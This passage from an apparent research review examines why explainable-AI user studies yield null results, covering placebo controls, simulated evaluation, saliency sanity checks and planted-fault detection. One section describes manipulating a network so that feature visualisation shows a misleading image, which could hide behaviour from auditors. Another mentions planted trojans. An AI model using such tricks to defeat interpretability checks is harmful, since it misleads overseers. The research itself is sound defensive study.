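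The table applies the 5-point threshold to three null results. The 90% intervals for Anchor and the hotel study are rescaled from the published 95% intervals, again assuming a normal distribution. The last row covers expert-written explanations in the experiment on positive and negative product reviews that *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed.

| Comparison | Estimated gain (points) | 90% interval | Rules out a 5-point gain? |
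|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, income records | +5.0 | −2.2 to +12.2 | No |
| LIME, predicting the hotel-review classifier | about 0 | −4.6 to +4.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| Expert explanations, product reviews | 0 | within about ±1 | Yes |

All three results would appear in a literature review as "no significant effect". The Anchor result is inconclusive. Even if the estimate had been zero, its 90% interval would have run from −7.2 to +7.2, so the experiment could not have shown that Anchor's effect was negligible. The hotel study did show that LIME's effect was negligible if the threshold is 5 points, but not if it is 4. The expert explanations made almost no difference to people's decisions.

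### Five assumptions that a study tests together

When a study has ruled out a worthwhile gain, the researchers still have to work out why there was none. They expected the explanation to help because they assumed all of the following:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it correctly describes what the model does.
2. It contains the information that the task requires.
3. The reader does not already have that information.
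4. The reader can extract the information from the explanation and use it.
5. The measure and the sample would register the resulting gain.

If all five are true, performance should improve measurably. If it doesn't, either at least one is false or chance has hidden the effect, but the result doesn't show which.

If the hotel study had given people a complete and accurate account of every cue the classifier uses, but in a language none of them could read, they would have guessed no better than the comparison group. A larger sample would only have made this result more certain, but a translator could have solved the problem without changing the explanation's content. A false explanation in clear English would have led to equally poor scores, and a translator would not have helped.

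Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what a human can understand, so a text people cannot read is no explanation to them. The null result therefore counts against the text people received, but not against the analysis behind it. Something similar may have happened in the 2018 photograph study, where neural networks apparently extracted information from heatmaps that did not help people.

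A rough calculation shows how little a null result implicates any particular assumption. Suppose that each of the five has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, and that a gain appears exactly when all five are true. Before the study, the probability that the explanation is unfaithful is 20%. After a null result, it is:

0.2 / (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 30%

This holds even if chance played no part. The probabilities are invented, and a researcher with good reason to doubt one assumption should consider it more likely to have failed. But anyone who treats a null result as proof that a method gives false explanations must already have been fairly sure of the other four assumptions.

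### Controls that narrow down the cause

Researchers can learn more by adding a group for which they know some of the assumptions hold. For example, they can train a classifier to rely on a particular cue, such as whether a review mentions a spouse, and edit reviews to confirm that it does. They can then write the correct explanation themselves and give it to one group of participants, while another group gets the explanation method's output.

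If people do well with the correct explanation, the readers, the task and the sample were probably adequate, and the fault lies in what the method produced. In the calculation above, the probability that the method's explanation is unfaithful would rise from 30% to 56%. If people do no better with the correct explanation, some other failure is enough to explain the null result, and the probability falls back to 20%. The hotel study came close to running this control with its linear classifier, whose weights were accurate by construction but still didn't help people predict its outputs.

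In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) wrote correct explanations by hand for a chess experiment. Crowdworkers practised puzzles with a program that recommended the best move after a mistake. One group also received an informative reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Another received a placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but adds no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The rest saw only the recommended move. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored the participants' speed and number of moves.

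People who had received real reasons averaged 0.129 on the new puzzles, compared with 0.110 for those who had received no reasons and 0.102 for the placebo group. Only the difference between real reasons and placebos was significant. Because the researchers knew that the reasons were correct and relevant, they could look for other explanations of why real reasons had not significantly outperformed no reasons. They suspected that reading the messages had annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The sample may also have been too small. After the researchers removed unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts, 208 of the 371 test attempts remained, from 70 people. Discarding that many attempts after the fact could also have shifted the averages.

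A placebo group controls for everything about an explanation except its content, which can change the conclusion about a method. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 crowdworkers which of two models would better predict the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model had been trained on Los Angeles listings, so it did worse in New York even though it had looked more accurate in earlier checks. People saw bar charts of the features that most influenced each model's predictions, except for one group, which saw random bars.

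People shown random bars as a placebo chose correctly 54.8% of the time, and people shown the weights of lasso regression, a simple linear model, did so 54.2% of the time. The lasso weights seem to help a little when compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but not when compared with the placebo. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, did better at 61.6%.

Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown random bars, the placebo group, chose the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them. This rule would have given the right answer in 6 out of 10 cases in one version of the task and 5 out of 10 in the other. The placebo group scored 60.2% and 49.5%, close to what the rule would produce.

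Placebos can also show that an explanation helped less than it seemed to. In the experiment on deceptive text reanalysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, three types of explanation improved people's decisions, including randomly placed highlights. The random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for LIME's highlights, so only about 3 of LIME's 10 points seem to come from its choice of words. Perhaps highlights of any kind made people more willing to follow the AI.

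Comparisons with placebo explanations also need enough data. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used language models as the readers. Their accuracy was 47.9% with real written explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 45.0% with none. The differences were not significant, but for one of the two models the 95% interval for the effect of real explanations ranged from more than halving the odds of a correct answer to doubling them. That interval is too wide to establish that real explanations are no better than placebos.

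Testing experts helps to show whether a null result reflects the participants' lack of skill or a lack of usable information in the explanation. Two of the researchers from the patched-photograph study, for example, took their own test. But experts may already know what the explanation would tell them, so the fair comparison is between experts with the explanation and experts without it.

Researchers can check relatively easily in advance what readers already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first having a small group do the task without explanations, then estimating how much an ideal decision-maker could add to their answers by using the explanations. If the researchers had done this before the product-review experiment, they could have predicted that even expert explanations would not help.

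### Using an algorithm as the reader

An algorithm that learns to use explanations can show whether they contain the information a task requires, whatever people manage to do with them. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call such a test a SimEval, short for simulated evaluation. They designed it to help researchers choose which explanation methods to test on people. It works as follows:

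- The researchers choose a question with a known answer, such as what the income model will predict for a given person.
- They generate many examples, each containing what a participant would see, including the explanation.
- They train a small neural network on some of the examples to answer the question, and test it on others.
- They repeat the process with other explanation methods and without any explanation.

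If the network does clearly better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that helps to answer the question. Chen and colleagues compared networks with people on three tasks. One was to predict the output of a model of people's incomes. Another showed a piece of furniture with its dimensions and the price a model gave it, and asked whether making it longer would raise the price. The third was to detect whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced some high earners' missing ages. The results for people on the income task came from Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowdworkers for each type of explanation.

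The networks in the table had 16 training examples in the income and furniture tasks, about as many as people had. In the faulty-data task, both networks and people saw information about 1,000 individuals for each model they judged. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can see directly how it works.

| Task | Explanation | Network's accuracy | People's accuracy |
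|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the income model | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Would a longer item cost more? | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Detect faulty data | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

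The furniture task shows how this separates two causes of failure. SHAP helped neither people nor the network. Even after 1,000 training examples, the network's accuracy was 65% with SHAP and 60% without any explanation. The likely reason is that SHAP's scores don't show how changing an item would change its price. A positive score for length means that the item's length contributed to its high price, which doesn't imply that a longer item would cost more. A bigger sample or better-trained participants would therefore have made little difference.

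LIME's weights describe how the price changes when the dimensions change slightly, which is much closer to what the task requires. With these weights, the network was right 94.5% of the time. People also improved, but they scored 25 points lower than the network, and their individual scores varied widely because many of them learned to use the weights and others did not. The weights contained the information people needed, so the difficulty was in using it. SHAP was much more useful than LIME for detecting faulty data, so neither method is better in general.

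The simulations also bear on Anchor's inconclusive result. With Anchor's rules, the network's accuracy on the income model rose by 5 to 10 points, depending on how many training examples it had. The rules evidently contain some information about the model, which makes it more plausible that the experiment with students missed a real gain. But the network saw the explanation of the case it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal avoided in their forward test, and a rule that helps predict the case it explains may not help predict others. LIME's explanations also included LIME's own estimate of the model's output, and without such extras the network's accuracy with LIME fell from 94.2% to 86.3%. The network's results are also only loosely comparable with people's, because the human figures for the income model combine forward and counterfactual tests.

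A failure by the algorithm is weaker evidence than a success, since the algorithm may be a poor learner. When Chen and colleagues replaced the network in the furniture task with a method based on decision trees, accuracy with LIME was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who had stopped at 16 would have wrongly concluded that LIME's weights were useless for the task.

A network's success with an explanation doesn't mean that people will benefit from it. The network might learn to use a perfect explanation written in a language people can't read, and it can process far more numbers than a person can. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to discount the network's results when explanations are complicated. They also advise checking faithfulness separately, because a network can learn to exploit explanations that would mislead a person.

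When an algorithm stands in for a human reader, how much an explanation helps also depends on how much the algorithm already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an explanation that depends only on the input and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has both and knows exactly how they relate to the right answer, because that reader could work out everything useful in the explanation without seeing it. Such explanations are valuable only to readers with limited data, time or reasoning ability, so a network trained on thousands of examples is a poor stand-in for a person who has seen sixteen.

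## The case that the explanation methods are at fault

When explanations do not help people, the obvious suspect is the explanations. Written out in full, the argument against them runs as follows:

1. If an explanation describes a model accurately and contains what a task requires, a competent reader who lacks that information will do better with it.
2. The readers in the study were competent and lacked the information, and the test would have registered a worthwhile gain.
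3. They did no better.
4. Therefore the explanation described the model inaccurately, or it did not contain what the task required.

A user study tests five assumptions together. According to this argument, the one that failed is either the explanation's faithfulness or its relevance. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the study establishes only premise 3, and defenders of the method will reject premise 2. To blame a method with confidence, researchers need evidence that does not depend on how well people perform. Some have obtained it by altering a model and checking whether the explanation changes too.

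### Randomising the model

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should look different once the network has lost everything it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Take a trained image classifier and compute the heatmap for a photograph, such as one of a junco (a small bird).
2. Replace the weights in the layers nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
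3. Work down through the network in this way until no learned weights remain. For the classifier Inception v3, this took 17 steps.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

The simplest kind of heatmap, the gradient, scores each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the network's output. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation also computes the gradient, but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so a developer can't use them to find out what a particular network has learned.

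In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the data instead. They shuffled the labels of a set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network had learned nothing that applied to new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Integrated gradients, one of the two techniques in the hotel study, had a mixed result. The signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. But the outline of the bird remained visible after several steps, because the technique multiplies a gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference value, usually black. With a black reference, black pixels score zero whatever the network does, so a white digit on a black background stays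 visible even when the gradients are random. People who look only at where a map is bright may mistake the shape of the object for the network's reasoning. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

These results count against Guided Backpropagation, but they can't explain every null result. Grad-CAM passed both tests, and its heatmaps still did not help people predict the behavior of the model that answered questions about photographs.

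### Doubts about the randomisation test

A heatmap can also stay the same for a good reason. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and an accurate map would highlight it in both cases. So they designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for untrained ones.

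Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different weakness in the randomisation test. Maps score well by changing, and pure noise changes completely every time, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. They also tested faithfulness more directly, by blurring parts of an image and checking whether the model's output changed most where the map's scores were highest. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the gradient and integrated gradients, although both had looked better under randomisation.

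The maps stay similar partly because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out the lake in a photograph, the layers above cannot respond to it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some similarity between the two maps is therefore a sign of accuracy.

Neither reply justifies a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, and Yona and Greenfeld say so. The replies do weaken the case for using one test, on one kind of image, to rank or discard methods. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves hoped their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

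The same dispute has since recurred over sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those of autoencoders trained on fully trained models. These scores measure how well an automatically generated description of a feature matches what activates it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when their features were used to edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

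Either the autoencoders had learned little or the scores couldn't detect what they had learned. Korznikov and colleagues cautiously conclude that the current scores aren't enough to show that the features are meaningful. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives some reason to think the scores are at fault. In tests on an image model, its new measures dropped sharply when untrained or random features replaced trained ones, while an older measure barely changed.

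### Making a feature visualisation show something else

Feature visualisation has a more basic problem, because its synthetic images look nothing like the photographs a network normally processes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this to build a unit that responds to feathers but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They began with two existing units of Inception V1, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, and added:

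- a small classifier that recognises whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time;
- two intermediate units, one of which passes on the feather signal only for photographs, while the other passes on the doughnut signal only for synthetic images;
- a final unit that adds the two signals together.

Feature visualisation uses only synthetic images. If someone alters a network's final unit to carry a doughnut signal whenever the input is synthetic, the method picks up only that signal. Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

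A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from an auditor. Most networks have not been tampered with, however, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the ordinary Inception V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class. They compared the activations that visualisations of these units produced in earlier layers with the activations that photographs produced. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In these layers, the activations from a synthetic cat image were no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than to those from a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

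They also proved a theorem about what visualisation can guarantee. Ideally, it finds the input that activates a unit most and the one that activates it least. Let f(x) be the unit's activation on an image x, with f_max and f_min as its extremes. A person who knows these extremes can always guess the midpoint for a new image, and the error will be at most:

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Two units can have the same most and least activating images even if one responds to nearly every photograph of a dog and the other to almost none. Knowing that the function is linear does not help either, unless it has only one input.

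The theorem concerns guarantees, and real networks may behave much better than the worst case. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images helped people more than having no images, so visualisations contain some information about how Inception V1 treats photographs. Feature visualisation can fail a faithfulness check and still help people with a sufficiently easy task.

### Larger models and slightly harder questions

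In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the methods were adequate and the older networks were just hard to understand. They repeated the photograph-choosing task on nine vision models. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (Inception V1) and 89 million, and their training sets had between about 1 million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

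People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model when they had photographs as references. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every model the researchers made them for.

The 80% figure depended on an easy test, in which people had to tell the photographs that activated a unit most from those that activated it least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme test photographs, from about the 99th percentile of activation, and kept the same references. Accuracy fell steeply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

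This is good evidence that relevance is part of the problem. The crowdworkers did well on the easy trials, so they could understand and use the references. But the references showed only what activates a unit most, and people needed to know how it responds to more ordinary images. The less extreme pairs were also more alike, so even an ideal explanation might have helped less with them. The experiment also doesn't show that the models can't be explained. It rests on the assumption that single units are the right things to explain, and the researchers accept that a better method might reveal more.

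### Faults that nobody suspects

Developers often want explanations to help them find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and they usually don't know in advance what that is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on models in which they had planted faults. For instance, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal, such as the tag, to other images changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

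They then compared heatmaps from faulty and sound models, using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so the methods could confirm a suspicion that a model relied on the tag. The sound model ignored the tag, but its heatmaps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer could easily conclude that it relied on the tag too.

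The fault is harder to detect from X-rays without the tag, since a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. For three of the four attribution methods, the faulty and sound models' maps of these X-rays were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). The fault had apparently changed the maps, but a developer has only one model and so can't make this comparison, and the change would not point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) examines this kind of comparison and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown faults.

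In another experiment in the 2022 study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. One group saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

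| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user does not know what to look for. The ratings are slightly more encouraging. Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point and left the sound model's unchanged. But the faulty model still got a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital would need a much clearer signal.

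### Cases that the argument handles badly

The evidence so far supports the conclusion for particular methods and tasks. It does not support premise 1 in general, and the linear classifier in the hotel study is a counterexample. Its weights were exactly faithful, yet people who saw them were no better at predicting its verdicts. While the weights were on the screen, people who edited reviews flipped 36.7% of the verdicts, compared with 8.2% in the comparison group. After the researchers removed the weights, the two groups flipped 16.0% and 15.0%. People could use the weights while they saw them but retained too little to flip more verdicts later, and greater faithfulness could not have fixed this because the weights were already exactly faithful.

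An explanation can be useful without being fully faithful. The word list that helped people most against BERT came from a model that imitated BERT but gave different predictions on nearly 12% of reviews.

LIME helped students predict the outputs of a model of people's incomes, but not those of a model of film reviews. It may work better on tables than on text, but this experiment doesn't establish that. If we treat the two groups as independent, the estimated gain was about 10 points larger for the income model, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +23. A real difference would be evidence against LIME being simply unfaithful, because an unfaithful method should have failed in both cases.

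The "bittersweet" review, whose edited version Anchor's rule did not cover, also shows how LIME can mislead. The model had classified the original as positive. LIME gave its estimate a baseline of 0.91 and assigned each of five words a weight smaller than 0.04, so removing any of them should have made little difference. The edit replaced three of the five, and the model then classified the review as negative. Hase and Bansal suggest that LIME had failed to identify the features the prediction depended on. But one of the replacements was "devoid", and LIME's weights contain no information about words that were not in the original review, so they may have been accurate for the words they covered but irrelevant to the edit. It can be hard to tell whether an explanation is inaccurate or irrelevant to an edit, even with a single example and full access to the model's output.

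### From one method to a family

Researchers often treat a failure of one method as evidence against all methods like it. This is reasonable only if the other methods share whatever caused the failure.

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM on its own passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. The failure therefore seems to come from the way Guided Backpropagation alters gradients. It extends to other methods that use this step, but it isn't evidence against feature attribution as a whole.

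The problem with the hospital tag affects every attribution method. An attribution divides responsibility among the parts of one input, so even an accurate one cannot reveal a tag that is missing from the image. Similarly, the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues applies to every method that shows only what activates a unit most and least, however realistic the images look.

Attribution methods can also do poorly when the relevant signal is present. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted 12 trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and tested whether interpretability tools help people discover them. Sixteen attribution methods did poorly even with access to images that contained the triggers, which suggests a shared weakness at this task. Seven tools that synthesise inputs from scratch did better, though still with much room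 for improvement. However, feature visualisation, which is also a synthesis method, did worse than ordinary photographs in other experiments, so neither family is better for every purpose.

Null results for several methods are weaker evidence about a whole family of explanation methods when they all come from one study. Hase and Bansal compared five methods using the same kinds of test and similarly small groups of students, so a weakness in the design could have hidden gains from all of them.

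### What to do with a method that fails

Repairing an explanation method makes sense when the cause of its failure is specific and its family of methods can supply the information the task needs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to repair feature visualisation by guiding the synthetic images towards the statistics of real ones, and reports that people find the resulting images easier to understand than those from earlier techniques. The images may still not be more useful, so a repaired method should have to beat photographs and pass the similarity check on an ordinary network.

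If a whole family of methods lacks the information, researners need a different kind of method or a different kind of model. Geirhos and colleagues think visualisation researchers could either move away from images that maximise activation or build networks with enough known structure to make the images reliable. Zimmermann and colleagues also want models designed to be interpretable. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 on people would cost about $25,000, so they released their data to let others develop an automatic measure of interpretability and train models to score well on it. An automatic measure would also need checking, because random autoencoders have easily obtained good scores.

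Users can also keep a flawed method for the jobs it does well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and only alongside other evidence. The advice on attribution in the 2022 study is almost the reverse. A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a visible tag should compute heatmaps for the associated class on images that contain the tag. Given the false alarms, it would be wise to test the suspicion by removing the tag as well.

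For the research group with the highlighting technique, the editing data in the hotel study are more useful than the null results on prediction. Participants flipped 23.6% of BERT's verdicts while they could see highlights from integrated gradients, compared with 14.4% with LIME's highlights and 15.0% with none. Editing the words that integrated gradients highlighted also lowered BERT's confidence more than editing the words that LIME highlighted. LIME's highlights were probably poor guides to which words affected BERT's verdicts, so a group whose technique resembles LIME should work on the technique. Integrated gradients did find words that affected the verdicts, so a group with similar results would have more reason to examine what its participants had to remember and predict.

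## The case that the studies are at fault

A research group whose highlights mark the right words but still don't help people predict the model could reasonably suspect the experiment. Its argument would be:

1. A null result counts against an explanation method only if the readers resemble the people who would use the method, the task requires what the explanation provides, and the measure would register a gain.
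2. The studies with null results used unsuitable readers, tasks or measures.
3. Suitable ones would have shown a benefit.
4. Therefore the null results are weak evidence against the methods.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish the conclusion. Premise 3 is the much stronger claim that the methods work. Pointing out flaws in a study can't support that claim, because a study too poor to show that highlights are useless can't show that they help either.

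Of the five assumptions that a user study tests together, the argument blames those about the reader and the test.

### Too few studies and too many weak ones

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing a term such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They discarded 16 of these as off topic, read the rest, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested explanations on people.

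The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and left out the term "user study", the usual name for such an experiment. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Still, Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people.

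Pičulin and colleagues focus more on quality. They report that most of the user studies fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline or use of placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings had little in common with real users and settings.

Having too few user studies is a different problem from having weak ones. If nobody has tested a method on people, we don't know whether it helps them, but a shortage of studies can't explain away a null result from a study that was run. Weakness can, but only in studies that have the relevant flaw. More studies would fix the shortage but not the weakness if they were also small and tested the wrong readers.

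Premise 2 therefore needs an argument for each study. Even if most user studies are poor, the ones with null results may be among the better ones. The hotel study, for instance, had a comparison group without highlights, and Hase and Bansal took care that participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

### Measures that miss a benefit

Satisfaction surveys can miss a real benefit. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had practised with real reasons for the best move did better on new puzzles than people who had practised with placebos. Both groups then rated the practice session, the program and the power of its explanations, and none of these ratings differed significantly between them (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). If anything, the group given real reasons rated the explanations as less powerful than the placebo group did.

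The timing of the test also mattered. During practice, the placebo group had the highest average score, 0.130, compared with 0.126 for people who received real reasons and 0.119 for people who received none. Its lead over the last group was significant. On the new puzzles, which came without messages, the placebo group's average fell by about a fifth. If the experiment had ended after practice, the researchers might have concluded that placebo explanations help people play chess.

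The same team then tried an easier subject in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to receive the largest total payout. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages. One group also received an informative explanation, another a placebo, and the third no message. All three then worked through ten new cases without help.

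The researchers scored the answers by the error in years and by the bonus each person earned. The bonus fell by a quarter of its maximum for every year of error, down to zero. The table gives the p-value for each comparison.

| Comparison | Error in years | Bonus earned |
|---|---|---|
| Informative explanations against placebos | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Informative explanations against none | 0.073 | 0.036 |
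| Placebos against none | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Informative explanations were significantly better than none on only one of the two scores, bonus and average error, even though both come from the same answers. A choice ten years out reduced the bonus no more than one four years out, so a few terrible choices affected the average error much more than the bonus. Either score is defensible, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could report a null result or a success. Participants were equally satisfied with placebos and informative explanations, so a satisfaction survey would again have missed the difference.

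These experiments support premise 1, because whether a real benefit appeared depended on the measure. They do not support premise 3. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves in both experiments, so the results don't show that any automatic method produces useful explanations.

### Readers and tasks that leave nothing to gain

Many studies recruit workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022) objects that these workers don't represent any particular field, need or context of use. Even the same person may want a different explanation when more is at stake.

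Chess provides an extreme example of an explanation method that works only for readers with the right knowledge. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, along with AlphaZero's own moves. The grandmasters solved more positions of the same kind afterwards than before. Crowdworkers who know only the rules would presumably have learned nothing from these positions, so a study of them would have produced a null result that revealed little about the method.

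This was a before-and-after comparison of four people, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Experts did no better than lay people in the first experiments on feature visualisation. Anyone who blames the participants for a null result therefore needs to say which skill they lacked and why the explanation requires it.

The task can also give people too little reason to read an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they could gain from it. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes,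 explanations made little difference. Larger rewards also led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive to read can be. Suppose a crowdworker earns £9 an hour and takes ten seconds to read an explanation, which costs 2.5 pence of working time. If the explanation raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, reading it pays only when a correct answer is worth more than:

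2.5 pence / 0.10 = 25 pence

Workers who receive no bonus have a financial incentive to skip the explanation. Most people are too conscientious to act on money alone, but this incentive may help explain why participants in the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues often spent less than five seconds on an explanation. A doctor who could be responsible for a wrong diagnosis has far more reason to read one.

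Researchers also often test explanations on simplified tasks, such as predicting the model's output, instead of the decisions they care about. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two in 2020 and, according to Spillner and colleagues, could not predict the results on actual decisions from results on the simplified tasks. Whether an explanation helps people predict a model is therefore weaker evidence of whether it helps them make decisions, and this applies to positive results as much as null ones.

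### Better designs with modest results

If unrealistic tasks were the main cause of null results, explanations should help more in realistic ones. The evidence is mixed. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that in experiments on AI-assisted mushroom hunting, where a mistake could be dangerous, visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions. But Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, found that explanations did not help with two other concrete applications, detecting fraud and matching papers to reviewers.

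A placebo control also hasn't revealed large hidden benefits. Dinu and colleagues compared explanations with a placebo of random bars in an experiment on Airbnb prices. They drew every chart in the same style, showed the models in random order and knew which model was better. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the two versions of the task, one with 19 numeric features and one with eight features added. Ridge regression, like lasso, is a simple linear model.

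| Explanation | 19 features | Eight features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's advantage over the placebo was 3 points in one version and 9 in the other. The ridge weights were the best explanation in the first version and the worst in the second, where people would have done better with random bars. Dinu and colleagues concluded that the explanations helped only marginally in this task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

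A defender could still object that the participants were novices, and Dinu and colleagues accept that they measured only whether a novice can pick the more accurate of two models from a ranked list of features. The difficulty of the individual listings also mattered more than almost anything else, and there were only ten listings. But the results weaken the argument that null results came from the lack of a placebo or a clear right answer.

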